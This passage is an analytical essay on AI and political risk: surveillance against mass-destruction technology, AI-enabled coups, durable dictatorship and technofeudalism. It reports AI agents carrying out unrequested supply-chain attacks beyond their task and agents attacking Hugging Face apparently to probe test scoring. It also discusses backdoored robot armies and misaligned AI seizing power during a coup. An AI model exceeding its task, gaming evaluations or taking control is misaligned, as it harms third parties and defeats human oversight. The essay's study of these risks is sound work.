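Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5% or 10%. The reason is that nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose that the number could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, and that 10,000 people are willing. Reducing them to 5,000 helps only if the number required is above 5,000, and the chance of that is

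log₁₀(2) / 4 ≈ 7.5%

The same reasoning applies to the police. If they stop 99% of the 10,000, 100 remain, and the risk falls by only half. To remove nearly all of the risk, they would have to stop 99.99%, which is why Bostrom's remedy is so extreme.

He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, around the neck. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. It would be far cheaper than renting computing power equal to a human brain's to watch each person, because the software only has to recognise suspicious activity.

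A cheap system could still make many mistakes. If one person in a million is a potential mass murderer, there are about 8,000 in the world. Software that wrongly accuses one innocent person in 10,000 would accuse 800,000 innocent people, or about 100 for each potential mass murderer. Before any attack, few voters would accept locking up people in that proportion, but Bostrom expects that the public would accept it after a few great cities had been destroyed.

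### How fear and resistance feed each other

Bostrom says little about the dangers of his remedy because he thinks they are already well known. Daniel Schmachtenberger gives them as much weight as the catastrophes the remedy is meant to prevent. In his interview with Neurohacker Collective, he argues that regulators worldwide must examine powerful new kinds of technology before release. For example, scientists working in a secure laboratory under ethical review may develop a gene-editing method to treat cancer, but once they publish it, people with basic equipment can use it for any purpose without review. He also says he would not trust any system of government proposed so far to regulate such technology.

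He distrusts such a system because of what happens after it exists. The more power an office has, the more it attracts people who want power, and the ruthless will do things to win it that decent people won't. A decent ruler then loses to them or becomes more like them. Even founders with good intentions have built something worth capturing. He compares this to American parties that strengthen the presidency while they hold it and regret it when their opponents win.

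People who foresee total control will resist the measures meant to prevent catastrophe. Jamie Wheal, the interviewer, observed that suspicion of international authority had spread well beyond the far right, and that even people who normally favour collective action might respond with anything from passive resistance to violent revolt. Schmachtenberger said they were right to be afraid. But if their resistance prevents any agreement, the dangerous races continue. A disaster or a narrow escape then strengthens the case for control, and the dispute over it begins again. The programme note from The Consilience Project also describes powerful control systems developing in response to growing destructive capacity.

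If fear of disaster strengthens control and fear of tyranny weakens it, the two pressures push society back towards the middle. It might settle there or swing from side to side, so this loop doesn't produce two attractors by itself. Total control is an attractor only if control reinforces itself, perhaps because surveillance makes opposition harder to organise. Breakdown is one only if each disaster makes the next more likely, perhaps by destroying the institutions that could have prevented it. Both processes are plausible at the extremes, and they leave room for a stable middle if people correct course early enough.

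Governments tend to take more power in emergencies. *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), a short notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, summarises Kemp's argument that politicians have done so throughout history. It is harder to say whether they give it back. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many states adopted emergency powers without formally declaring an emergency. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, warns that they stretched their normal constitutional rules to do this, and may have set a precedent for less clear-cut emergencies.

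However, governments did lift the lockdowns, and according to the same article, some conservative governments were inclined to lift them earlier because they disliked the heavy public spending. Cost would restrain surveillance much less, because a lockdown keeps costing a government money, whereas Bostrom thinks the Panopticon might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. So although the pandemic shows that governments will give up expensive powers, it is much weaker evidence that they would give up cheap ones.

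### When does the dilemma bind?

The dilemma is that a civilisation must choose between catastrophe and unaccountable control. For surveillance of individuals, the argument has four premises:

1. The power to cause mass destruction becomes cheap and widely held.
2. Defences can't keep up with it.
3. Only central surveillance can stop people from using it.
4. Nobody can hold the people who run that surveillance to account.

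The argument holds only if all four conditions are true of the same technology at the same time. If cheap weapons never arrive or defences keep pace, drastic control is unnecessary. If narrower measures work, society can prevent the catastrophe without watching everyone. If people can hold the watchers to account, they live under heavy surveillance but can still replace their rulers. The argument also depends on surveillance working. If it fails, a society could end up with both tyranny and catastrophe.

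If each premise had an even chance of being true, and the premises were independent, the dilemma would have only a 6% chance of holding. That is probably too low, because the premises tend to be true together. For example, a weapon that anyone can make from household materials is both cheap and hard to stop by restricting the ingredients.

### Is mass destruction becoming cheap?

The risk from a weapon depends on both how easy it is to make and how much it can destroy. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. Terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. The risk also grows with the number of people able to make the weapon. If one person in a million is willing to use it, the expected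 number of attackers is one when a million people are able and 100 when 100 million are.

The best recent evidence that harm can be easy to cause comes from hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tried a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, tampering with software that the victims relied on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs.

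These results suggest that skills that once took years to learn could soon be available to anyone with access to a model without safeguards. That access may be limited, because OpenAI's public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Bostrom notes that hacking is far less destructive than a nuclear weapon. To count as a black ball, it would have to do something like shut down power and water across whole continents for months, and a simulated attack on software is weak evidence that it could.

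OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which is evidence that AI systems can be dangerous even when no terrorist is involved. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Making everyone on Earth wear a camera would not have prevented the attack, but closer supervision of one company's experiments might have. If the most dangerous actors are AI systems run by a few large developers, the people who need watching are few and easy to find. That would change if comparable systems became cheap enough to run anywhere.

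Biology matters more for mass death, but the evidence there is weaker. In a randomised trial of 153 novices, 5.2% of those with help from AI models succeeded on the main measure of laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without. With numbers this small, a rough calculation can't rule out that AI cut the success rate by about four-fifths or nearly tripled it. The trial used models from mid-2025, and there has been no comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026. It gives reason to doubt that the mid-2025 models turned novices into virologists, but it provides little evidence about what expert groups could do with AI, or what novices could do with later models.

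So the first premise is becoming more plausible for hacking but remains unproven for biology, where the possible harm is largest.

### Could defences keep up?

The premise that defences can't keep up is strongest for physical weapons and weakest for software. A defender who finds a software flaw can send a fix to millions of machines within days, although many owners are slow to install it. Vaccines take longer to make and distribute. There may never be an adequate defence against a nuclear explosion, as Bostrom concedes.

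In Bostrom's scheme, a vulnerability opens when a dangerous technology arrives and closes when people can afford protection against it. If that takes 20 years, the world needs special controls for only 20 years. Whether inventors could develop the protection first is a question of technology policy. But rulers can use temporary controls to obtain permanent ones. A 20-year emergency would help leaders like those MacAskill describes, who use ten years in power to secure another twenty.

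### Is central surveillance the only remedy?

Many dangerous technologies depend on something scarce, and controlling it may be enough to prevent catastrophe. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because weapons-grade material is so hard to produce. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own the machines that make it. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who do dangerous work.

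These measures put the burden on a few thousand specialists and leave everyone else alone. The campaign against CFCs worked similarly, by controlling a product that relatively few factories made. Bostrom supports such partial remedies and thinks it might be prudent to start with them, but he objects that each one covers only some of the possible black balls. No licensing scheme, for example, could have controlled a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. He also objects that a new discovery can remove the scarcity a remedy depends on.

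The need for total surveillance therefore depends mainly on whether there is an invention that is extremely destructive, needs only common materials and can't be kept secret. Such an invention may be possible, but nobody has found one. If a hazard depends on scarce equipment, a government that wants to watch everyone should have to explain why it can't watch the equipment instead.

Bostrom's best reply is that governments might have only days or hours to respond to a new threat, which is too little time to build a reliable surveillance system. For example, a biologist could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it to kill millions. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a complete apparatus of control that someone could later switch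 on.

### Could anyone hold the watchers to account?

Bostrom suggests that the system could require the consent of several independent parties before it operates, and could show each official only the information needed for a decision. He calls this "structured transparency". A simple example shows its main weakness. Suppose five parties each hold a key, a would-be tyrant has a 20% chance of corrupting any one of them, and each has a 5% chance of being unavailable in a real emergency.

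| Keys required | Chance that a tyrant gets enough keys | Chance that the system works in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 99.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 77% |

The figures that favour requiring three keys of five hold only if corrupting one keyholder doesn't make it easier to corrupt the others. If a single party appoints all five, a tyrant who captures that party gets every key, even if the cryptography works perfectly. The system would be accountable only as long as courts, legislatures and rival parties remained independent, and Schmachtenberger argues that the value of controlling it gives ambitious people a strong reason to undermine them.

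His argument makes capture likely over a long enough period, but doesn't show that it is inevitable. For generations, elected governments have controlled armies that could overthrow them, and in many countries the army has never tried. But armies are made up of people who can refuse orders, and the Panopticon would need far fewer people. A regime that captured such a system might or might not last.

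Deciding whether to use surveillance to prevent catastrophe means comparing the risk of collapse with the risk of permanent tyranny. Suppose a dangerous period will last 20 years, with a 2% chance of global collapse each year, or 33% overall. Surveillance would lower the yearly chance to 0.2%, or 4% overall, but would add some chance of tyranny. If tyranny is as bad as collapse, surveillance is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about 29 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. If tyranny is ten times worse because it never ends, the limit is about three points. If the catastrophe is extinction, the limit might be much higher.

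A careful project to prevent catastrophe could even make tyranny less likely. Bostrom argues that such a project, begun in calm conditions, might pre-empt a much more dangerous one that a frightened government would start after an attack. This argument is fair only if the careful project has strong safeguards and keeps them after an attack, when the government in control of it would be just as frightened.

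Accountability is harder still for advanced AI. Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a possible Type 2a vulnerability, in which a leading developer has to launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone less careful. An international authority could ban unsafe systems and inspect data centres without watching ordinary citizens. But to detect or defeat banned AI, it may need very capable AI of its own, just as Bostrom suggests that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons to deter cheats. If those systems obey the authority completely, it no longer depends on soldiers and officials who could refuse its orders. If they don't, the authority may itself cause the loss of control it was set up to prevent.

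## Would authoritarian rule spread and last?

AI might make power easier to seize and easier to keep, but either effect could occur without the other. AI could make coups more common without making the resulting regimes last longer, or it could help existing dictatorships survive without creating new ones.

### How AI could help someone take power

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev, declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Special forces officers refused to storm the Russian parliament, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that even an established dictator relies on supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that they can desert him. A leader could rule without these supporters if he had an army of loyal drones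 and robots and a civil service of AI systems.

Replacing human commanders with AI would make a coup more likely to succeed, partly because copies of an AI system behave alike. Suppose a coup needs 20 army units, and each human commander independently has an 80% chance of going along with it. The plotter's main obstacle is having to persuade 20 different people, since all 20 will go along only about 1% of the time. If copies of a single AI system run the units instead, and that system also has an 80% chance of obeying, the copies will all obey or all refuse, so the coup succeeds 80% of the time.

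The same uniformity could defeat him. If the developers have trained the system to reject unlawful orders, and the training works, every copy will reject them, and he won't find another regiment willing to obey. Whether automating an army favours coups therefore depends on whose orders the machines accept when orders conflict, which engineers and officials will have settled long before any crisis.

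A plotter might therefore try to corrupt the software. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention cyberattacks, instructions planted by insiders, and *backdoors*, which are hidden features that let someone take control of a system. A robot army with a backdoor could obey the elected government for years and pass every inspection, then change sides within seconds of receiving a signal. The sender might work for a foreign enemy or for the company that built the robots, or might already hold office and want more power, in which case the seizure is a *self-coup*. Foreign enemies would find cyberattacks especially attractive, since a successful one could both disarm the weapons' owner and give the attacker control of them.

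The plotter might not need the state's army. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a company at the technological frontier could build its own automated force, and could do so very quickly once robots are building robots. They calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Their calculation mistakenly halves the volume of each drone, but eight billion drones of the correct volume would still just about fit. The company would also have to manufacture the drones, guide them to their targets and keep the project secret from governments that already have armies, all of which would be harder than storing them.

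### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A state or company could also come to dominate by growing faster than everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose size at time t is

E(t) = exp(tⁿ)

If n is 1, this is ordinary exponential growth, and if n is greater than 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Suppose that country A follows the same path as country B but is ahead by a time c. The ratio of their sizes is then

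exp[(t + c)ⁿ − tⁿ]

With n = 1 and c = 1, A is always about 2.7 times as large as B. With n = 2 and the same lead, A is 2.7 times as large at the start, 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2, even though it is no better governed and only started earlier.

Nobody knows whether AI would produce growth of this kind, or for how long. The formula also leaves out imitation. Countries that industrialised late, such as Japan and South Korea, grew faster than the leaders because they could copy what already worked. If the leader runs into a physical limit, such as a shortage of land or energy, its rivals can catch up. The leader's advantage may therefore be temporary, and its political effect depends on how the leader uses it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a leader could make the advantage permanent by buying up scarce minerals and the best sites for power stations, or by building huge solar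 farms at sea or in space, where the law is unclear. It could also use its influence to write the international rules.

They give two reasons to think that the leader might be a dictatorship. Authoritarian governments can hold down consumption and invest more of what the country produces, and they may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. The savings rate could matter a great deal if robots are as profitable as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate. In their example, a $100,000 robot earns about $200,000 a year. If two countries start with equal numbers of robots, and one reinvests 60% of those earnings while the other reinvests 30%, the first will have about five times as many robots after five years.

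But MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect such a profitable industry to attract a lot of outside investment. Foreign investors may prefer a country where courts can stop the government from confiscating a factory, and their money could more than make up for a democracy's lower savings.

Even if a democracy won the race, most of the world might live under authoritarian rule, because only the democracy's own citizens could vote its government out. So for people elsewhere, which country wins matters less than whether any country gets far enough ahead to rule them.

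### Trusting the machines

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to take over a country. One reader argues in a comment that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems because humans couldn't easily keep the systems in check during the coup, which would give misaligned systems a good opportunity to take power for themselves. Attempts at a human takeover could therefore also make an AI takeover more likely, mostly by reducing the chance that nobody takes over.

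A patient would-be dictator has good reason to wait until AI systems are reliably obedient. But if he thinks a rival may move first, he has a reason to act with systems he doesn't fully trust. Competition between would-be dictators is therefore dangerous even if none of them would take that risk without rivals.

Most politicians and generals don't control an AI company, so they would also depend on a company's engineers to adapt its system for a coup, and later to update and repair it. The engineers could refuse, as the officers did in Moscow, or keep a backdoor for themselves. But there would be far fewer engineers than soldiers replaced by the AI, so a plotter would have fewer people to bribe or threaten. The engineers would be least able to restrain a plotter who runs the company himself and has AI do most of the engineering.

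### What has brought dictatorships down?

Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were inherently short-lived or ended by chance. These regimes, such as Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's, tried to remake human behaviour through terror and an all-embracing ideology. Ordinary authoritarian regimes demand less of their subjects, and Caplan notes that they have been quite durable, so there is little doubt that authoritarian rule can last. It is less clear whether AI would let a single regime last for centuries, or let totalitarian regimes last as long as authoritarian ones have.

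Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes could have lasted much longer than they did. He admits he has few cases, since the Soviet bloc regimes fell together and basically count as one. But the ways regimes have fallen or softened show what a future ruler would have to prevent, and AI would affect each one differently.

Defeat in war ended Nazi Germany. According to Caplan, Hitler could probably have ruled for life if he had been more cautious, because he faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. AI would make defeat more likely for any dictator who falls behind. A regime that shuts out foreign influence, as North Korea has, also shuts out foreign ideas. Caplan expects its neighbours to overwhelm such a regime in the long run, though it might last a few generations. If leads widen as quickly as in the growth formula, it might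 last only a few years. Nuclear weapons could protect it for longer, unless its rivals developed a working missile defence.

Dictators also make terrible mistakes because people are afraid to bring them bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AI could help by detecting a failed harvest directly from satellite images, without relying on officials who fear for their careers or families. But a ruler who has engineers retrain any system that contradicts him will end up with one that agrees with him. AI would also be better at measuring crops and troop movements than at discovering what people think, because frightened people hide their opinions.

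### The problem of succession

Caplan considers succession the main weakness of totalitarian rule. After Stalin died, Nikita Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and made criticism of Stalin part of the party line. The leaders who replaced Khrushchev suppressed that criticism, but they grew old, and by 1985 it was hard to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over. The party chose Gorbachev, who was 54, and his moderate reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping took power within a few years of Mao's death and in effect privatised farming.

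Caplan argues that these systems changed because their new leaders were no longer willing to accept the loss of lives and wealth. Senior officials had travelled or read enough to know that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. Caplan rejects the popular explanation that the systems changed because they didn't work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

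Caplan is persuasive about timing, but his account leaves room for economic failure as a cause. If the Soviet Union had been as rich as West Germany, its officials would have had less reason to lose faith in the regime. Poor economic performance may have brought the regime down by weakening that faith, though not by driving hungry crowds to revolt. A dictatorship that AI had made rich would be safer in this respect, even without better police.

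Technology could also address the problem of succession directly, most simply by keeping the ruler alive. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power today if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. He also suggests that a regime could use brain scans to keep secret sceptics out of the party, or genetic tests to exclude people predisposed to critical thinking.

Even a poor test could work well if the regime repeated it. Suppose that a third of candidates are secret sceptics, that reaching the top takes five promotions, and that a scan before each one catches half of the remaining sceptics without rejecting any loyalists. Sceptics would make up about 1.5% of the candidates who pass all five scans. This assumes that passing one scan doesn't make a sceptic more likely to pass the next. If the same people fool the scan every time, the later scans catch nobody and a fifth of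 the final candidates are sceptics. The scans would also miss any official who loses faith after the last one.

A ruler could also leave his government to an AI system that keeps following his wishes, perhaps for as long as the stored minds that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would last. But someone must decide when the ruler is dead or too ill to govern. If the system decides, it could remove him while he is healthy. If a doctor or a committee decides, his rivals will compete to control them, because they can end his rule.

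### Palace coups and revolts

Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in a palace coup in 1964. A ruler's colleagues would have few means of doing this if his army were made up of robots that obeyed only him. But somebody would have to maintain the robots. If three administrators could each take over the army alone, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so, the ruler would last about 34 years on average. He could require all three to approve every order, so that none of them could take the army alone, but then he would again depend on people who could refuse him, which he had automated the army to avoid.

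If several people share control of the AI from the beginning, they can fall out. Plotters who have just betrayed one government have little reason to trust each other, and whoever strikes first with an obedient army may take sole control. Members could protect themselves by each commanding a separate force, but the group would then be less able to act as a single ruler. AI would protect a lone ruler better than a junta, although a lone ruler's regime is more vulnerable to an accident or illness.

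Caplan thinks better surveillance would probably not make totalitarian rule last longer, because such regimes were already extremely stable as long as their leaders remained committed. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep Soviet citizens afraid. He thinks the greatest danger to such a regime comes from secret sceptics inside the party, whom street cameras do little to expose.

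Robot police may do more than cameras to keep an authoritarian government in power. In October 1989, East German security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march past them, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The state knew who its opponents were, but it lacked a force that was certain to shoot and leaders who were certain to give the order. AI could supply the force, but obedient machines would have made no difference if the leaders were unwilling to give the order, as many were by 1989.

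### What Chinese police purchases show

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence about AI and protest. It tested whether facial-recognition software and the regime in China strengthen each other. The study combined records of local unrest from GDELT, a database of events, with government purchasing contracts and data on the software that AI firms registered and exported. The data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million contracts between 2013 and 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

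The supposed cycle has several steps, and the researchers tested each of them.

| Step | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest leads police to buy AI | Purchases before and after local unrest | They rise mainly in the quarter straight after it |
| Police AI reduces unrest | The effect of protest-friendly weather in places with more and less police AI | Such weather produces less unrest where police have more AI |
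| Contracts lead to new software | A firm's output before and after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest | About 10 more products, or 48.6%, within two years |
| The firms become internationally competitive | Whether such a contract makes a firm more likely to begin exporting | The likelihood triples |

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could find more protest in places with more AI even if the AI worked. The first two steps use the weather to avoid this problem. Weather affects whether people gather in the street, but the police don't control it, and it has no obvious direct influence on which software they buy. So if weather that favours protest produces less unrest where police have more AI, the AI is a plausible reason. Beraja and colleagues also checked AI bought by other branches of government, and it made no such difference. This counts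 against the explanation that places with more AI are simply richer or better run.

In the third step, firms that won police contracts had not been producing software any faster than others before their first such contract, which suggests that police were not simply choosing firms that were about to grow anyway. Police contracts also led to more new software than contracts from other government departments in places with similar levels of unrest, including more software for commercial customers. Firms without contracts did not appear to suffer and, if anything, gained.

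Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police staff and shifted their hiring towards skilled desk jobs. Even this early technology seems to have weakened the human check by replacing some of the people who would have to face a crowd.

The study is good evidence that police AI can reduce local protest, but much weaker evidence about whether AI keeps a regime in power. The Communist Party ruled throughout the period, so the data include no case of the regime falling for comparison. Local protests may also have posed little danger to it, and if Caplan is right, the danger comes from senior officials, whom the study doesn't cover. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI yet.

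The measure of unrest may also be biased, because GDELT compiles its events from news reports. If places with more police AI also became better at suppressing news of protests, unrest would appear to fall more than it did. The check on other departments' AI only partly addresses this, because the same police might control both the cameras and the local press. Protesters might also move to a neighbouring town or wait for a better moment. Results from a rich and highly organised state may not apply to a government that can't keep its cameras running.

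### Does censorship slow a dictatorship down?

Many economists would expect dictatorships to fall behind in technology. Inventors have less reason to take risks when the state can seize what they build, and rulers have reason to fear changes that could create rival centres of wealth. Even China's most successful entrepreneurs are not safe from the state. Beraja and colleagues write that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, spent months in detention after angering the party.

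Their results show that this disadvantage needn't apply to a technology the ruler wants for himself. They cite Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany as earlier cases of undemocratic governments that paid for innovation and drew strength from it. But police contracts in calm areas also led firms to produce more commercial software, so the benefit doesn't depend on repression. Democracies can gain it too, as when American military research helped to create the internet.

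Beraja and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the new products were modest improvements rather than fundamental inventions. Facial recognition suits a dictatorship because the police want it to be as accurate as possible. A general AI system that can reason about history and politics suits it less well. Restricting what the system may conclude may make it less useful to scientists and planners, but without restrictions officials can use it to learn what is wrong with the regime. Nobody has measured how much usefulness censorship would remove. A government could reduce the loss by giving uncensored systems only to people it trusts, though Caplan thinks those are the people whose doubts it should fear most.

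Cheap exports of surveillance systems may help authoritarian rule spread, because rulers can buy a working system without having a technology industry of their own. They then depend on foreign suppliers for updates and spare parts, and those suppliers may keep access to the system.

### One world regime or several

All of this assumes that there are other countries to compare with, learn from or lose to. Caplan argues that totalitarian rulers face a dilemma as long as freer countries exist. If they let their officials see the outside world, the officials lose faith, but if they don't, the country falls behind. A totalitarian world state would escape the dilemma, because nobody could see a better way of life elsewhere and the state would have no rivals to fall behind. It could forbid all change, which is an easier rule to follow than allowing only safe changes.

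A world of several totalitarian states might last too. Caplan's example is the three warring powers in George Orwell's *1984*. Officials who travelled would find the same misery everywhere, and permanent war would give each government an enemy to blame. Each state would have to keep up only with two other stagnant ones.

But the number of states matters a great deal. Suppose that each totalitarian state has a 0.1% chance per year of turning liberal, independently of the others. The chance that none does so in a century is 90% for a single world state, 74% for three states and about one in 66 million for 180 states. A single liberal country wouldn't free the others, and they might conquer it. But if it survived, their officials could compare their own countries with it, and the dilemma would return. This is why Caplan fears a shrinking number of countries and would expect secession to help.

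Ordinary dictatorships could fill the world without any of this, even if each regime lasted only 30 years before another replaced it. People would still have some hope, since a change of regime might lead to something better, and they might be able to flee in the meantime. Rulers would also still be under pressure to let people learn and invent. The claim that AI will produce many dictatorships is therefore very different from the claim that it will produce one permanent dictatorship, and the evidence from China bears mainly on the first.

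In the chapter, as reported on the blog Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also warns that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could help bring about a totalitarian one.

Caplan's 5% estimate combines the chance that a world regime would arise with the chance that it would then last a thousand years. Even if such a regime were certain to arise, its yearly chance of falling, if constant, could be no higher than 0.3%. If it had only a 10% chance of arising, it would need a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years, which means a yearly chance of falling of about 0.07%. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, dictatorship ended in the poorest countries at ten times that rate, and individual regimes must have fallen at least as often. The estimate therefore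 makes sense only if a world regime would be far more durable than any dictatorship on record. Caplan's argument about the lack of an outside world gives a reason to expect this, but no way to calculate how much more durable the regime would be.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also considers such outcomes not particularly likely, because the regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and other countries. AI might solve the technical problems, robot police could suppress the citizens, and a country that had outgrown all the others would have little to fear from them. But a regime seeking to rule the world would need all three advantages at about the same time, and until it had them, its rivals would have a reason and a chance to stop it.

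Caplan allowed a thousand years for the necessary technology to arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If they are right, some of the inventions Caplan feared could arrive while today's rulers are still in office, and courts, parliaments and foreign governments would have only a few years to respond.

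## Would automation produce a feudal order?

A feudal order could arise without a coup. If machines did nearly all the work, their owners would receive nearly all the income, and everyone else would live on whatever the owners or the government gave them. This order would be feudal only if several private owners also commanded force of their own and the people below them had no other way to live.

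### What made feudalism feudal

In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, Morozov describes two accounts of medieval feudalism. Marxists treat it as a way of producing goods and taking them from the people who produce them. Peasants had their own tools and animals and could use common land, so they largely ran their own farms. The lord took part of what they produced by appealing to custom or law, backed by violence or the threat of it. A capitalist can usually do without the violence, because workers who own no land or tools have to sell their labour to live. Most non-Marxist historians treat feudalism as a political system in which private lords ruled arbitrarily over people who owed them personal allegiance and had no impartial state to appeal to.

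| Feature | Medieval Europe | An automated economy with few owners |
|---|---|---|
| Main asset | Land | Machines, chips, energy and land |
| Who commands force | Lords and their knights | States today, perhaps private robot forces later |
| Why people depend on owners | Lords control the land and the courts | People own too little to live on, and nobody needs their labour |
| What owners need from them | Labour, rent and soldiers | Perhaps nothing |
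| How rank passes on | Inheritance | Inheritance |

Medieval lords needed their peasants' labour, which gave the peasants some power. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, the surviving labourers could demand higher wages, and England's landowners passed laws to hold wages down. The owners of an automated economy would have no reason to work people hard or stop them from leaving, but they would also lose nothing if those people starved. A peasant with a field could feed himself if his lord disappeared, but a person living on an allowance from the owners could not. So people would probably be less exploited than the comparison with feudalism suggests, but more dependent on the owners.

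### Has technofeudalism already arrived?

In *Neo-Feudalism And The Crisis Of Capitalist Hegemony*, Linardakis (2025) traces the word "neo-feudalism" to about 75 years ago, when writers used it for nostalgia and for ideologies that appealed to traditional hierarchy.

The best-known current version comes from Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister. In his book *Technofeudalism* (2023), he argues that capitalism has already given way to something worse. The new system runs on "cloud capital", the networked machines and software that companies such as Amazon and Google use to steer what people see and buy. He argues that Amazon's site is not a market, because one company decides which buyers meet which sellers and takes a cut of the sales, which he calls rent. In his analogy, the sellers are like vassals, and the users, who supply data for nothing, are like serfs. *Technofeudalism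 reviewed by Geert Lovink* (2024) remarks that Varoufakis is not interested in debating others with similar ideas. One of them is the political theorist Jodi Dean, who thinks force and domination now matter so much in production that we can no longer pretend workers and employers meet as free equals.

Morozov answered earlier versions of this argument in 2022, arguing that the technology companies are ordinary capitalists. A landlord can live on rent without doing any work, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its research spending from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion on research in 2020 and employed over a million people. Google doesn't own the web pages its search results link to, so a rival with enough money could index the same pages. For Marx, even a firm with no workers was capitalist, and its income was profit.

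The spending figures show that these companies do more than collect rent, but not how much of the money improved products and how much kept rivals out. Morozov considers the reply that such investment pays for "predation" rather than production, but finds "predation" too vague a term to be useful.

His objection about the state is stronger. The American state did much to build the American technology industry and still works closely with it, whereas the term "technofeudalism" suggests weak states that have lost their sovereignty to companies. Today's companies may earn money as landlords do, but they don't have private armies as feudal lords did. A seller whom Amazon expels may lose his business, but Amazon can't imprison him or use force to collect its fees.

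New Left Review's *Same as It Ever Was*, a reply to Morozov by one of the writers he criticised, argues that capitalism may be turning into something else. Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, answers a renewed attack by Morozov and the philosopher Frédéric Lordon's fear that the concept distracts people from the need to break with capitalism as such. Part of the dispute is therefore about what the left should fight, and settling it would not show what automation will do. If Marx's definition is right, a fully automated economy with private owners would still be capitalist, but most people in it could be as dependent as serfs.

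### When machines stop needing workers

Wages spread income widely because production needs labour and nearly everyone can supply it. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that advanced AI and robotics would end this. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without more people to use them. As the rich accumulate capital, each unit of it therefore earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. If robots can use the tools instead, this correction stops.

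The key quantity is the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. It measures how strongly firms switch between capital and labour when their relative price changes. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use about 2% more machines per worker. In the standard model where σ is constant, the ratio of capital income to labour income is

R = R₀ × k^((σ − 1)/σ)

where R₀ is the ratio at the start and k is the factor by which capital per worker has grown. Suppose that capital starts with 40% of all income and that capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to 6%. If σ is 2, it rises to 68%, and after a thousandfold growth it would reach 95%. The dividing line is σ = 1, where the share doesn't change.

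The evidence indicates that the economy has so far been below that line. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found very robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. Capital's share has nevertheless stayed between about 20% and 40% in rich countries, because inventions kept making each worker more productive, so the effective supply of labour grew along with capital. None of these studies could include data on machines that do everything a worker does.

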